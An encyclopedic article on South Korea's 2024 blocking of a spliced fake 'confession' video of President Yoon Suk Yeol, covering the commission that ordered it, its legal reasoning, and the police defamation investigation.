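# The Korea Communications Standards Commission's blocking of the 2024 fake "confession" video of President Yoon Suk Yeol

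## The video and the commission that blocked it

The fake "confession" video of President Yoon Suk Yeol is a 46-second clip in which Yoon, then president of South Korea, appears to tell the nation that he has ruined it. An anonymous user posted it on TikTok in November 2023 under a title that called it fictional. It drew wide attention only in February 2024, less than seven weeks before a parliamentary election. On 23 February, at the request of the Seoul police, the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), which then reviewed South Korea's broadcasts and internet content, decided to have the video removed and blocked on the grounds that it was likely to cause social confusion. The police also opened a criminal investigation. The clip's maker had cut it together from a real speech, but early news reports described it as a deepfake, meaning video, images or sound made or altered with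 artificial intelligence so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

Yoon, a conservative and former prosecutor general, won the presidency in March 2022. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025 after his declaration of martial law in December 2024, according to Freedom House's *South Korea*.

### What the video contained

The Korean title, 가상으로 꾸며본 윤대통령 양심고백 연설, has several English versions. Article 21 Net, a coalition of human rights and media groups named after the constitution's free speech article, uses "A virtual confession speech by President Yoon" in its bilingual report *윤석열 정부의 표현의 자유 침해 실상을 밝힌다* (2024). The Korea Herald used "President Yoon's Fictionalized Sincere Confession Speech" in an article that the Thai newspaper The Nation carried as *Fake compilation video featuring President Yoon goes viral* (2024). "Virtual" is the weaker translation, because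 the Korean phrase means that someone made the speech up. The American fact-checking site Lead Stories, in *South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol Did NOT Make 'Confession Of Conscience'* (2024), judged that this phrase made clear the video was fake.

In Article 21 Net's translation, Yoon says that he has "been enforcing laws that torment the people" and that his "incompetent and corrupt" government has indulged in privilege and cheating. He says his dictionary has "political revenge but no livelihood of people". "Livelihood" is the usual word in Korean politics for the economic welfare of ordinary households. In the transcript that Lead Stories published, he also says the government has driven shopkeepers, the self-employed and the homeless to despair, and he ends with "Thank you".

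Lead Stories, relying on Korean press reports of the police investigation, dates the first TikTok post to 23 November 2023. *Police probe satirical edited video featuring President Yoon* (Yoon Min-sik, The Korea Herald, 2024) reports that the video also appeared on Instagram that month.

Accounts of the source footage differ slightly. Lead Stories reports that the Seoul police traced it to one campaign speech Yoon gave on 23 February 2022, two weeks before the presidential vote and exactly two years before the block. The Nation also describes a televised speech from that month. The Korea Times' wire report *Yoon's office warns of strong response to fabricated video of president* describes a TV debate instead, and other accounts mention more than one speech. The police version is the most specific and probably the right one.

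### Splicing and deepfakes

Splicing a video takes an ordinary editing program and some patience. The editor marks where each useful word or phrase in a recording begins and ends, preferably at a breath or a pause, then cuts out those pieces and joins them in a new order. The sound and picture stay together, so the lips match the words within each piece. The head may jump or the pitch of the voice may shift, but only at the joins. If all the pieces come from one speech, the suit, lighting and backdrop also match.

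A challenger's campaign speech is easy to edit into a fake confession because it is full of criticism of the sitting government and mentions of the candidate's own name. An editor can replace the incumbent's name with the candidate's, so that the candidate seems to condemn himself. Yoon was running against the party in power in February 2022, so the "incompetent and corrupt" government in the clip was in all likelihood the outgoing one in his original speech.

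The line about the dictionary probably came about in a similar way. The Korean is *jeongchi bobok-eun isseodo minsaeng-eun eopseumnida* ("though there is political revenge, there is no livelihood"). Both nouns carry the same particle, *-eun*, so the sentence stays grammatical if they are swapped. Swapping them turns it into a promise of livelihood and no revenge, which is much more like what a candidate would say on television. This is a guess at the original wording, but it shows how little an editor may have to change.

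To make a deepfake, developers train a machine-learning model on many hours of the same sort of footage until it can produce the person's face and voice. The model then generates new pictures and sound to fit a script. Yoon's own campaign had openly used this technique in the 2022 race. The Seoul company DeepBrain AI built an avatar of him from 20 hours of audio and video, according to *AI for President*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI. The avatar answered voters' questions, and viewers knew they were watching an animation.

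Yoon did say the words in the confession video, but the editor misrepresented him by rearranging them and cutting others. The editor could use only words that Yoon had said, a limit that the maker of a deepfake does not have. Software that detects deepfakes by looking for traces of AI generation should find none in a simple splice, but anyone who has the original speech can identify the edits by comparing it with the video. English-speaking journalists often call such low-tech fakes "cheap fakes". Poynter (2024), an American journalism institute, applied the term to misleadingly edited clips of President Joe Biden.

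Whether the video was made with artificial intelligence mattered under South Korean election law. The newly added Article 82-8 banned certain campaign material in the 90 days before a vote. The text that Lead Stories reproduces covers sounds and images that are made with artificial intelligence and hard to tell from real ones. A video made by cutting and splicing footage does not obviously fit that description.

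### How a spliced video became a "deepfake"

The police found the video on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook accounts that they attributed to a single user, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Request KCSC to Block Fake Video of President Yoon*. Other people then shared it, many with a shortened title. The South China Morning Post's *South Korea's Yoon accused of using 'fake news' crackdown to gag dissent* reports that the part identifying the clip as fiction was often left out, which led lawmakers and news media to suspect a deepfake.

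Lead Stories documented an unlabelled copy that a TikTok account posted on 22 February 2024, the day before the block. The account titled it "President Yoon Suk Yeol's Confession of Conscience Speech", without saying it was fictional. This copy runs for 53 seconds, seven more than the version in most news reports, and Lead Stories does not explain the difference. Its caption contains the same lines that newspapers quoted from the shorter version, so it looks like a variant of the same edit rather than a second fake. Lead Stories also found several accounts that had reposted the video with its original title, so viewers in late February could have seen it with or without the label. Kim Soo-kyung, the presidential office's spokesperson, said on 23 February that unlabelled copies were spreading widely and that even a labelled version should therefore be removed.

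On 22 February, before the KCSC met, Asia Business Daily reported that DeepBrain AI, the company behind the campaign avatar, had analysed the video and concluded that it was spliced together from speeches Yoon gave as a candidate and was not a deepfake. The Korea Herald made the same point in its reports of 24 and 26 February.

Some coverage still called the video a deepfake. On 23 February the same outlet ran Asia Business Daily's *War Against Deepfakes... US Biden and Trump Also*, which presents Yoon as a victim of deepfakes in its text and captions, but a few lines later calls the clip a "spliced video". According to that article, the KCSC judged the clip to be the first domestic deepfake of its kind. In the outlet's report from the day before, the commission calls it the first *fake* video of Yoon ahead of the general election, which is more believable. The KCSC's reason, as quoted in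 The Nation, was that the public might think the president had made the remarks, and this applies to a splice as well as to a deepfake. In early March the newspaper columnist Kang Joo-an still used the video in *Which is worse, fake news or false reports?* to illustrate the arrival of deepfakes in Korean politics, though he also called it satirical.

The National Union of Media Workers accused the authorities of mislabeling the video "deepfake disinformation" because they had no legal basis for acting against plain satire, the South China Morning Post reports. The presidential office's published remarks only partly support this accusation, since its spokesperson used the phrase "false and fabricated".

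### The commission

The KCSC is easy to confuse with the Korea Communications Commission, which was a government agency under the president with powers over broadcasting licences and the telecommunications market. The KCSC dealt with content. The *Act on the Establishment and Operation of Korea Communications Commission* set up both bodies, and an English text is available from the Korea Legislation Research Institute.

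Under Article 21 of the act, the KCSC reviewed radio and television programmes and could decide on sanctions against broadcasters, which the Korea Communications Commission then imposed. It also reviewed public information on communications networks, with the aim of "nurturing sound communications ethics", and could issue correction requests, which were formal demands that a platform or network operator delete content or block access to it. Its online remit extended well beyond illegal material. Article 21 Net complains that the review standards covered "harmful" information, excessive profanity and content causing social chaos, categories it considers too vague for a body with the power to censor.

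Under Article 18, the president appoints all nine members to three-year terms, renewable once. He chooses three himself. He appoints another three on the recommendation of the Speaker of the National Assembly, who must first consult the leaders of the parliamentary groups, and the last three on the recommendation of the parliamentary committee in charge of the field. The act also requires the commission to work independently and forbids outside interference with its members.

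The governing side nevertheless starts with an advantage. Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Appoints Moon Jae-wan and Lee Jung-ok as Successors* explains that, by custom, the Speaker's three seats go to one nominee each of the Speaker, the ruling party and the opposition. The president's three nominees and the ruling party's one make four, so the governing side needs only one friendly nominee among the other five for a majority. Article 21 Net treats a pro-government majority as built into the structure. The design gave any president this advantage, and the review committee that has since replaced the KCSC fills its nine seats in the same way, as Digital Today reported in March 2026.

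In early 2024 the balance was far more lopsided than is customary. On 22 January Yoon appointed a law professor, Moon Jae-wan, and a former broadcasting executive, Lee Jung-ok, to replace two members he had recently dismissed amid disputes over swearing and a breach of confidentiality. Asia Business Daily reports that this left six members from the governing side and one from the opposition, with two seats empty while the National Assembly discussed them. The act requires a majority of sitting members to attend a full meeting and a majority of those present to agree. With seven members in office, four made a quorum, so the governing side could meet and decide without the opposition member.

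Ryu Hee-rim chaired the commission at the time of the block, according to Open Net (2024), a digital rights group in the coalition. He was already controversial. Article 21 Net accused him of getting relatives and acquaintances to file complaints about news reports so that the commission would have complaints to review. It also noted that he was under investigation for a possible conflict of interest and that his own staff wanted him to resign. In July 2024, the day after Ryu's term ended, Yoon reappointed him to the commission and its members again elected him chair, according to Asia Business Daily.

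### The election and the campaign against "fake news"

Yoon's approval ratings were low ahead of the National Assembly election on 10 April 2024. His government had spent months denouncing "fake news". The best-known case concerned a report that Yoon, as a prosecutor in 2011, had helped to cover up a crime. In September 2023 prosecutors raided the online outlet Newstapa and the broadcaster JTBC over the story and charged several journalists with defamation, the South China Morning Post reports. JTBC and two other broadcasters were fined. As part of the wider effort, the KCSC announced a rapid review system for fake news, covering defamatory posts and content that might cause social confusion.

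Critics accused the government of using its regulators and prosecutors against people who embarrassed it. Kim Seo-joong, a communications professor at Sungkonghoe University in Seoul, told the South China Morning Post that the government was highly sensitive to criticism and had no qualms about threatening news outlets. The ruling People Power Party answered that left-leaning journalists, sympathetic to the previous liberal government, filled the media with distorted reports, and that officials were only correcting the imbalance.

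Worry about faked videos did have some basis, though. Before the 2022 local elections, a fake clip of Yoon endorsing his party's candidate for governor of Namhae, a rural county, caused a political row. Between 29 January and the third week of February 2024, the National Election Commission counted 129 posts, including deepfakes, that it suspected of breaking the election law. The election commission does not seem to have targeted the confession video. The day before the KCSC met, Asia Business Daily reported that when the clip went viral, the election commission considered it hard to regard as a fake or deepfake connected with the April campaign, and thought it did not break the election law.

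## How the block worked, from police request to platform

The Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency started the process with a letter asking the KCSC to have the confession video removed from TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. According to Asia Business Daily, the police cited the act that established the commission, the commission's own review rules, and the Network Act, the main South Korean statute on online content. The request was not binding, so the commission's members had to decide for themselves whether the video broke the review rules.

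The Korea Times reports that the police made their request on Thursday 22 February 2024 and that the KCSC granted it unanimously in an emergency meeting the next day. The members who met belonged to the communications review subcommittee, a small panel that handled internet content. Neither The Korea Times nor The Nation names them or gives the number of posts they reviewed. The unanimous vote is not very informative, since the governing side dominated the commission.

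The news reports all date the decision to 23 February, but two pages on Open Net's website give other dates. One gives 23 March, which cannot be right, because the same page describes a press conference on 27 February at which Open Net and other groups protested against the decision. The other, *Eight Civil Society Organizations of Article 21 Net engage in online action* (2024), gives 21 February. That may be the date of the police letter, since the page also says the meeting took place two days after the police demand.

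### What the platforms did

The KCSC sent correction requests to companies, which carried them out, because it had no means of removing a video itself. A government decree allowed it to ask a company to delete or block content, suspend or close a user's account, label material harmful to minors, or take other measures that the commission considered necessary. The company then had to report back without delay on what it had done. The decree's text appears in an annex to the Seoul Administrative Court's *2016구합62993 시정요구 처분 취소 청구의 소* (2017), a judgment on an earlier block.

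The KCSC blocked whole websites by writing to the network operators that connect South Korean homes and phones to the internet. This method is little use against a single video on a large platform. Because the connection is encrypted, an operator can tell that a customer is visiting TikTok but not which clip they are watching, so it could stop the clip only by blocking TikTok altogether. The commission therefore depended on the platforms to block the confession video.

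The Nation reported that the KCSC planned to write to Instagram and Facebook, both owned by Meta, and to TikTok. In its April 2024 statement, the coalition Article 21 Net counted 11 "global platform operators" but did not list them. The 11 may include services where other people had reposted the clip.

Meta and TikTok both complied, according to Open Net. It is less clear whether they deleted the posts everywhere or only hid them from viewers in South Korea. The Asia Business Daily wrote that the video "was deleted as of the 23rd", while Article 21 Net used the word "blocked". Platforms can block content in a single country. When YouTube blocked other fake videos of Yoon in February 2025, viewers in South Korea saw a notice that the content was unavailable in their country because of a legal complaint, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC Initiates Rapid Review Process*.

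After the block, Lead Stories still found reposted copies of the video, and on 1 April eight member organisations of Article 21 Net posted it on their own pages in protest.

### The commission's reasoning

The KCSC applied Article 8 of its review rules, which bans information "likely to significantly harm good morals and other social order" (Open Net's translation). The article lists content likely to cause serious social confusion as one kind of banned information. The subcommittee put the video in this category because it was, in words quoted by The Nation, "likely to mislead the public" into thinking Yoon had made the remarks.

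This argument requires both that viewers were likely to believe the video and that their belief was likely to cause serious confusion in society. The first is plausible for copies that had lost the word "fictional" from their titles, although Article 21 Net maintains that nobody of average understanding would have believed the content itself. The lawmakers and journalists who suspected a deepfake had obviously realised that Yoon never gave the speech.

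The second step, from misled viewers to social confusion, is weaker. The KCSC's published reasons, as the newspapers reported them, included no example of anyone doing anything because they were misled. The president's office denounced the clip as false on the day of the decision, and newspapers had already explained how the editor made it. In the commission's favour, the rule required only a likelihood of harm, an election was near, and a voter who sees a fake may never see the correction.

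The video was also three months old to the day, if Lead Stories has the right date for the first post. In its March 2024 report, Article 21 Net argued that an "emergency meeting" about a video from the previous year could only have been meant to protect the president's feelings or to clear away criticism before the election. That argument goes too far, because a clip that few people have seen can become a problem when it spreads, and this one spread in February, partly in unlabelled copies. But the video's age does count against the KCSC, because neither the police nor the commission pointed to any confusion the labelled original had caused in its three months online.

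The lack of AI matters less because Article 8 covers the effect of content, not the technique used to make it, so a spliced video could break the rule as easily as a deepfake. The members also could have known the video was spliced, since the press had reported it the day before.

The choice of target is more open to objection. In their letter, the police asked for action against posts titled "Virtual Confession Speech of President Yoon", the labelled version, which was least likely to fool anybody. Under the KCSC's own rules, "minimum regulation" was a basic principle of review, and members were to consider a work's artistic side and overall context. The subcommittee could arguably have used the decree's catch-all for other necessary measures to ask for clearer labels, or it could have acted against the unlabelled copies alone.

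### Whether the clause is too vague

South Korean constitutional law requires a rule that limits speech to be clear enough for people to know beforehand what they may not say. Article 21 Net argues that the social disorder clause fails this test. In April 2024, the coalition called the clause "vaguely defined". A year later, after the KCSC had used the clause against two more satirical videos of Yoon, the coalition went further in Open Net's *Condemns the KCSC for which censors satire contents that cause social disruption* (2025), which describes the clause as overbroad, prone to abuse and probably unconstitutional.

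Whether a video causes "social confusion" depends on how other people react. Someone who posts a video can check whether it is false or insults someone, but can hardly predict whether a panel will think it likely to unsettle the public. The KCSC itself had trouble being consistent. In 2021, under the previous liberal government, its subcommittee declined to act against eight YouTube posts about the sinking of the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship that investigators concluded a North Korean torpedo had hit in 2010. It later reversed itself by four votes to one. Asia Business Daily reports that the commission gave two reasons for acting against the posts: it had reconsidered the question of defamation, and its own first decision had been followed by "social confusion", such as survivors refusing to attend a ceremony for a new ship.

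The Constitutional Court has accepted a similar argument about vagueness before. In December 2010 it struck down a law that made it a crime to spread false communications with intent to harm the public interest. Prosecutors had used the law against a blogger known as Minerva, who wrote about the financial crisis. The court found "public interest" too unclear and abstract to tell citizens what the law prohibited. "Social confusion" is not obviously any clearer. The phrase also comes from the KCSC rather than parliament, since it appears in Article 8 of the review rules, which the founding act let the KCSC write itself.

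The commission has a respectable defence, though. Parliament gave it the job of reviewing online content for "sound communications ethics", and the decree allowed it to review illegal information, material harmful to minors, and other content that needed review. The Constitutional Court upheld this arrangement in February 2012, over dissents, in a case about a blogger's posts on industrial waste in cement. The majority admitted that "sound communications ethics" was somewhat abstract but took it to mean the minimum order and morality society requires of online communication. It added that harmful online content changes too fast for parliament to list every kind in advance.

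The constitution's ban on censorship does not help the commission's critics much. Yang Seon-hee and Kim Jae-young criticise the commission in *통신심의 실태에 관한 비판적 고찰*, a study of the subcommittee's 2010 minutes, but even they concede that the commission's reviews lack the formal features of the censorship that the constitution forbids. They argue that the reviews may still work as censorship in practice, because people who fear a block will say less.

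Neither ruling settles whether the social disorder clause was too loose. The 2010 case was about prison sentences and fines, whereas a correction request only takes down a post, and courts usually require more precision from criminal law. In the 2012 case, the court reviewed the statute, not the clause. One can accept that the KCSC could lawfully review content and still think the clause was too loose. Hwang Yong-suk made roughly this argument about social media posts in *표현매체로서 SNS(Social Network Service)에 대한 내용규제의 문제점 분석*, writing that regulators should define illegality clearly and intervene as little as possible.

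### Refusing, objecting and going to court

Article 21 Net told the platforms that they did not have to obey, and based on the text of the law, it was probably right. Under the version of the Network Act in the 2017 judgment's annex, a correction request could lead to a binding order for certain illegal content, such as material that violates the National Security Act. If a government ministry asked for action, the KCSC issued a correction request, and the operator refused, the Korea Communications Commission had to order the operator to comply. But the Act did not list causing social confusion as a type of illegal information, so a request on that ground could not lead to such an order.

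In practice, a company that sells advertising in South Korea will find it hard to ignore a request from the state. The Constitutional Court recognised this in 2012, when it held that people could challenge correction requests in court because the requests were more than advice. Part of its reasoning was that operators had to report back and could in some cases face an order.

The founding act also gave those affected a right to speak before the KCSC issued a request. The commission could skip this step if public safety or welfare made the request urgent, or if a hearing was clearly impractical because the commission had no contact details for the person. It could have used either exception here, since it called the meeting as an emergency and the poster was anonymous.

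Afterwards the platform or the user had 15 days to object, and the KCSC had another 15 to rule on the objection to its own decision. Nobody could object a second time. An objection had to include a name, address, telephone number and signature, so it was hardly a realistic option for the person who posted the confession video, whom the police were trying to identify.

That left the courts, where the best precedent is the case of North Korea Tech, a website about technology in North Korea run by Martyn Williams, a British journalist living in the United States. In March 2016 the KCSC asked nine network operators to block the whole site for spreading North Korean propaganda. Williams objected, the commission turned him down, and he sued. The KCSC argued that he had no right to sue because he was a foreigner and because it had addressed its request to the network operators, not to him. The Seoul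 Administrative Court disagreed, reasoning that Williams had directly lost the ability to publish in South Korea and that the government decree on correction requests let website operators like him object.

The court then annulled the block, although it agreed with the KCSC that some of the content was illegal, including links to banned North Korean news sites and instructions for listening to a state radio station. Other articles criticized the North, with one suggesting that its supposedly home-made tablets came from China and another that a North Korean game was a pirated copy of Angry Birds. The judges held that the KCSC could block a whole site only in exceptional cases where this was unavoidable. The KCSC had broken its own principle of minimum regulation by not checking how much of the site was illegal or whether blocking single pages would be enough.

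The maker of the confession video could have used the part of this ruling about the right to sue. The rest of the ruling would have helped less, because this time the KCSC targeted particular posts rather than a whole site. A challenger would have had to extend the argument about the number of pages blocked to cover the choice between blocking and labelling.

The Supreme Court read officials' powers similarly strictly in December 2025, in *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025). Two days before the April 2020 general election, the Daejeon city election commission had told the operator of a women's online forum to delete three crude posts, citing a ban on insulting a sex or a region in connection with a candidate or party for campaign purposes. One post urged readers to vote against left-wing parties, another attacked a journalist for singling out two female candidates with criminal records, and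 the third condemned a man who had thrown a stone at a campaigner. The court ruled that the insult itself had to relate directly to a candidate or party and be capable of affecting the election, and that none of the posts met that test. It sent the case back to the Daejeon High Court, which had sided with the officials.

Open Net's *Victory for Free Speech* (2026) welcomed the ruling as a check on arbitrary readings of election law. The ruling does not apply directly to the KCSC, which worked under a different statute. The case also shows how slow a lawsuit can be, since the operator won more than five and a half years after the election the posts were about. The judges could compare each post with the specific conditions in the election law, whereas the social disorder clause gives a court much less to check a post against.

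In its statements from February to April 2024, Article 21 Net asked the platforms to resist the block and offered legal support to people under police investigation. It did not announce a lawsuit against the block in those statements.

### The successor to the KCSC

In October 2025, a reorganisation replaced the KCSC with a new body, which OECD's *South Korea Blocks 64 AI Deepfake Porn Sites for Rights Violations* calls the Broadcasting Media Communications Review Committee. Some English-language reporters still use the old name. Like the KCSC, the new committee works through a communications review subcommittee and correction requests. Bae's *KCSC Blocks 4 Social Media Accounts for Defaming 'Comfort Women'* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the committee acted against four accounts that had disparaged victims of Japan's wartime sexual slavery.

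An amended Network Act came into force in July 2026. It requires large platforms to adopt their own policies on illegal and "false or manipulated" information, and it introduces fines for people who repeatedly post such material, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The regulator describes this as voluntary private regulation and denies that it is censorship (Lee, 2026, *It's Not Online Pre-Censorship*). By early September, only one of the nine designated companies had submitted its policy and data on how it was working. Google, Meta and TikTok were among those that had not. The regulator's chair told parliament that he had no adequate means of forcing them (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *플랫폼 9곳 중 1곳만 자율규제 자료 제출*).

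In July, Article 21 Net asked the new committee for clear review standards, this time on hate speech, and warned that vague ones could lead to excessive censorship. Two months later, the subcommittee unanimously blocked 11 Instagram and YouTube accounts that mocked the death of Roh Moo-hyun, a liberal former president who killed himself in 2009. The committee classed the material as harmful rather than illegal, according to Kim Su-yeon (2026), in *‘노무현 前대통령 조롱’ SNS 첫 접속차단*. The committee clearly still has the power to block lawful content, and this time used it under a liberal government to protect the memory of a liberal president. The case does not prove that the social disorder clause survives in its old wording.

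## The police investigation and the criminal charges

The police were already investigating a criminal case when they asked the KCSC to block the video. Yoon Min-sik reported in The Korea Herald that the People Power Party, the president's party, had filed a complaint under the Network Act earlier in February 2024, accusing the uploader of "defamation by means of false information" against the president.

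### Tracing the maker

On 26 February, three days after the block, Cho Ji-ho, the head of the Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency, told reporters that officers had the ID of the account that posted the video. They had also carried out a search to find out who was behind it. The police were then considering two offences, online defamation and a breach of the Public Official Election Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Launch Forced Investigation into 'SNS President Deepfake Video'*. ("Forced investigation" is a literal translation of the Korean term for compulsory measures such as searches.)

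Cho did not say what officers had searched. They had an account ID but no name, so they were probably seeking subscriber or login records rather than searching someone's home.

On 20 March the agency's cyber investigation unit announced that it had identified several people who had posted the video and was checking whether the video's maker was among them. The unit was investigating them for defamation. The Asia Business Daily's *Some Posters of 'President Spliced Video' Identified* does not mention the election law.

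Cho announced on 8 April, two days before the election, that the police had found the maker of the video. The man, who was in his fifties and lived outside the capital, had admitted making it, according to The Korea Times' *Police book man in his 50s for creating fabricated video of Yoon* (2024). Asked whether the man belonged to a party, Cho said the man was "working for a political party", but Cho would not name it. With the vote so close, most people would presumably have guessed an opposition party.

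The police had booked nine other people for sharing the video. They had questioned three and planned to question the other six. In South Korea, booking someone means formally registering them as a suspect, which does not require an arrest. The headline of The Asia Business Daily's *Police Detain 10 Individuals for Creating and Distributing 'President Yoon Seok-yeol Spliced Video'* is therefore misleading, because the article reports only bookings.

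Cho also mentioned a search and seizure at the April briefing. He may have meant the search he had announced in February or a second one, of the maker's home or devices. Neither newspaper lists what officers took. A home search could be very intrusive. In an earlier case over leaked documents about the justice minister, Im Hyun-ju, a journalist at the broadcaster MBC, watched officers read her old notebooks, go through her bedroom and take her phone and laptop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Raids, fines and digging through underwear drawers* (2024).

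The Asia Business Daily quoted a critic of the investigation as saying that one person under investigation, who had only shared the confession video, feared being treated like a political prisoner, put their shop up for sale and changed their social media account. The critic believed that the government and ruling party wanted to warn the public that even small gestures against the president could bring punishment. That is a guess about motives, but the investigation affects people who share such videos whatever the motive was.

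### The referral and the missing outcome

On 1 November 2024 the police referred the video's maker to prosecutors, who decide whether to charge a suspect. The police announced the referral a week later. In all, they referred five people for defamation and cleared five, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Send Producer of 'Fake Video Splicing President Yoon' to Prosecutors*.

The article also says that the police had investigated the maker "and 11 others", or twelve people in total. This is most likely a translation error, because the usual Korean phrase for "eleven people including Mr. A" is easy to misread as "Mr. A and eleven others". Even eleven is one more than the ten people booked in April, who were the maker and nine sharers. Ten is probably the right number of suspects, since five were referred and five were cleared. The police may have looked into one more person without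 booking them.

How prosecutors handled the five cases is not known. No indictment, dismissal or trial seems to have been reported, either before Yoon's removal in April 2025 or since. Prosecutors may have dropped the cases quietly or asked a judge for summary fines, which need no trial and attract little attention. They may also have left the cases open. The limitation period for this kind of defamation is seven years, so they could bring a charge over the original post until November 2030.

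Some other cases against Yoon's critics collapsed after he lost office. In May 2025 the state broadcaster KTV withdrew a criminal copyright complaint against the singer Baek Ja, who had parodied Yoon in a song video (Open Net, *KTV Withdraws the Copyright Complaint Over the Satirical Video of the President*, 2025). The same month, prosecutors cleared current and former reporters of the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun of defaming him, because they found that the reporters had not known their stories were false. But the wider investigation ended with nine people indicted (The Asia Business Daily, *Prosecutors Clear Former and Current Kyunghyang Shinmun Reporters of Defaming Yoon Suk-yeol*). Yoon's loss of office does not mean that prosecutors also dropped the confession video case.

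### Why the election charge was weak

Article 82-8, the 90-day ban on AI-made campaign material, took effect on 29 January 2024. According to Herald Business' *Police raid South Gyeongnam governor-elect's camp over deepfake, election interference allegations*, it applies only to deepfakes made or distributed for campaign purposes. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Labelling the video as fake is not a defence during the 90 days.

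If the maker first posted the video on 23 November 2023, he did so too early for the ban to apply. The election was 139 days away, the provision would not exist for more than two months, and a criminal law cannot apply retroactively. The people who shared the video in February 2024 could not use this defence, because the ban also covers distribution. Prosecutors might also have argued that the maker was still "posting" the video for as long as he left it online.

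The AI requirement was a problem for the case against all of them. The Korean text covers realistic fake material made with "artificial intelligence technology, etc." (*ingong jineung gisul deung*). A prosecutor could try to argue that "etc." includes ordinary editing software, but courts read criminal statutes narrowly, and the provision calls the banned material "deepfake videos, etc."

Prosecutors would also have had to prove a campaign purpose, meaning an aim to get someone elected or keep someone from being elected. Yoon was not a candidate in April 2024, and the published transcripts of the video contain no appeal to vote for or against anyone. Most criticism of a president may well lose his party votes, so that effect alone would not show a campaign purpose. The maker's job with a party was at best weak evidence of one.

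The authorities have since had clearer cases, involving both AI and actual candidates. During the 2025 presidential campaign, the National Election Commission took action against three people over AI-generated images and videos, some in the style of news reports, that targeted particular candidates. OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025) describes the case.

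Son Ji-won, a lawyer at Open Net, said at a press conference outside police headquarters on 27 February that she suspected the police had brought in Article 82-8 because their defamation case was weak (Open Net, 2024). Cho had responded to concerns about the election law the day before, saying that the police "will not arbitrarily punish" the uploader and were acting within a court-issued warrant. A warrant shows that a judge saw grounds for a search, but it does not settle whether the video broke the law.

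The police seem to have dropped the election charge without announcing it. They booked the ten suspects for defamation alone, and the November referral was also only for defamation. By then an election charge would normally have been too late, because the Public Official Election Act generally gives prosecutors six months after the vote to bring charges, and that period ended on 10 October 2024.

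### What counts as online defamation

Under the Network Act as it stood in 2024, online defamation meant publicly stating a fact, true or false, that harmed another person's reputation, with intent to disparage that person. The maximum penalty was seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (very roughly $37,000 at the time) if the statement was false, and three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won if it was true.

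Anyone can report this crime, so the ruling party could file the complaint. But the state cannot punish it against the victim's express wishes, so Yoon could have ended the case by saying that he did not want anyone punished. He had done so in 2021, when the police were investigating the former justice minister Cho Kuk for allegedly defaming him, and they closed the case, according to Choi in *Yoon Seok-yeol Submits Statement of No Punishment Request*. The November 2024 referral suggests that he did not do the same for the maker of the confession video. He may have stayed silent, since the law does not require the victim to ask for punishment.

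### Whether a labelled fiction states a fact

Son argued that the video could not be defamatory because it called itself fictional and offered opinions and judgments about Yoon without stating any facts. Open Net reports that Article 21 Net made much the same argument in April. The police gave no detailed public answer. According to Open Net, Cho said they would examine what the uploader had done and "with what intention", but this concerns a different part of the offence.

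The Supreme Court set out how to tell fact from opinion in a judgment of 26 June 2025, summarised in the *Korean Supreme Court Reports* (2025). A judge must ask whether the statement can be determined to be true or false, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the context, and the knowledge and experience of an average member of society. A pure opinion is not defamatory, but an opinion can be if it implies an underlying fact that would damage the person's reputation. This was a civil case decided after the referral, so it did not govern what the police did in 2024, but its test is useful for assessing the video.

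Most of the script is opinion by this test. No court could establish whether Yoon "ruined" the country or whether his government is "incompetent". The words "fraud" and "corruption" are closer to fact, but the video names no bribe, date or accomplice. Under the judgment, whoever makes such a vague accusation must produce some material to support it, which the other side can then challenge. This rule could hurt the video's maker in a civil suit if a court treated the corruption line as a factual claim.

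The video's most factual claim, implied by its form, is that Yoon gave this speech. That is easy to check and plainly false, and a politician's reputation would suffer if people believed he had confessed to corruption. This is the best argument for the police, and it is fairly strong against someone who knowingly shared the video without its label. It is weak against the maker, who said in the title that the speech was made up. The police included that label in their accusation, which according to The Asia Business Daily was that he posted a video titled "A Virtual Confession Speech by President Yoon".

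Anyone who shared the video believing the speech was real would have had another defence, because the more serious offence requires the person to know that the statement is false. This could explain why the police cleared some of the people who shared it, but the police have not published their reasons.

The same police unit had a stronger case in 2024 against a YouTuber who edited footage of a confirmation hearing. The edit made Kim Young-ho, the unification minister, seem to answer "I cannot say that" when a lawmaker asked whether Dokdo, islets that Japan also claims, was South Korean territory. The unit sent that case to prosecutors as defamation too, according to The Asia Business Daily's *YouTuber Distributing 'Kim Young-ho Minister Hearing Splicing' Sent to Prosecution*. The YouTuber misrepresented an answer at a real hearing, and viewers had every reason to believe it, whereas the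 confession video showed an invented event that would have been astonishing if true.

The June 2025 judgment also gives politicians some latitude. The judges reasoned that the public generally takes sweeping political attacks as rhetoric unless they come with specific facts, and that courts should not lightly impose liability for them. In that case, however, a lawmaker had linked a former president's confidante to money in a secret Swiss account. He said he had received a tip but could not show that it existed, and the Supreme Court found that he had stated false facts and that being a politician did not excuse them. The confession video contains nothing as specific as a Swiss account, but its maker posted anonymously, so it is uncertain whether he could have claimed this latitude even if he worked for a party.

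The police have accepted the distinction between fact and opinion in a case about Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung. In December 2025, officers in Seoul decided not to refer to prosecutors a columnist accused of defaming Lee, because they considered the column personal opinion and did not think it stated false facts, according to Financial News' *Police decide not to refer columnist who criticized President Lee to prosecutors* (2026).

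### Intent to disparage

Even if a court found a false statement of fact in the video, prosecutors would have to prove that the maker intended to disparage Yoon. The clip's obvious hostility would not be enough, because South Korean courts generally treat intent to disparage as the opposite of acting in the public interest. A speaker who attacks a politician over a public matter therefore has a good chance of acquittal.

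Intent to disparage was the decisive issue in another YouTuber's case in September 2026. Prosecutors had charged him with defamation under the Network Act for alleging that Lee Jae-myung built up a slush fund while mayor of Seongnam, a city near Seoul. The Incheon District Court acquitted him, according to the news agency Newspim. The court said intent to disparage was hard to find because Lee was a public figure and leading presidential candidate at the time and the allegation concerned the public interest, the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported.

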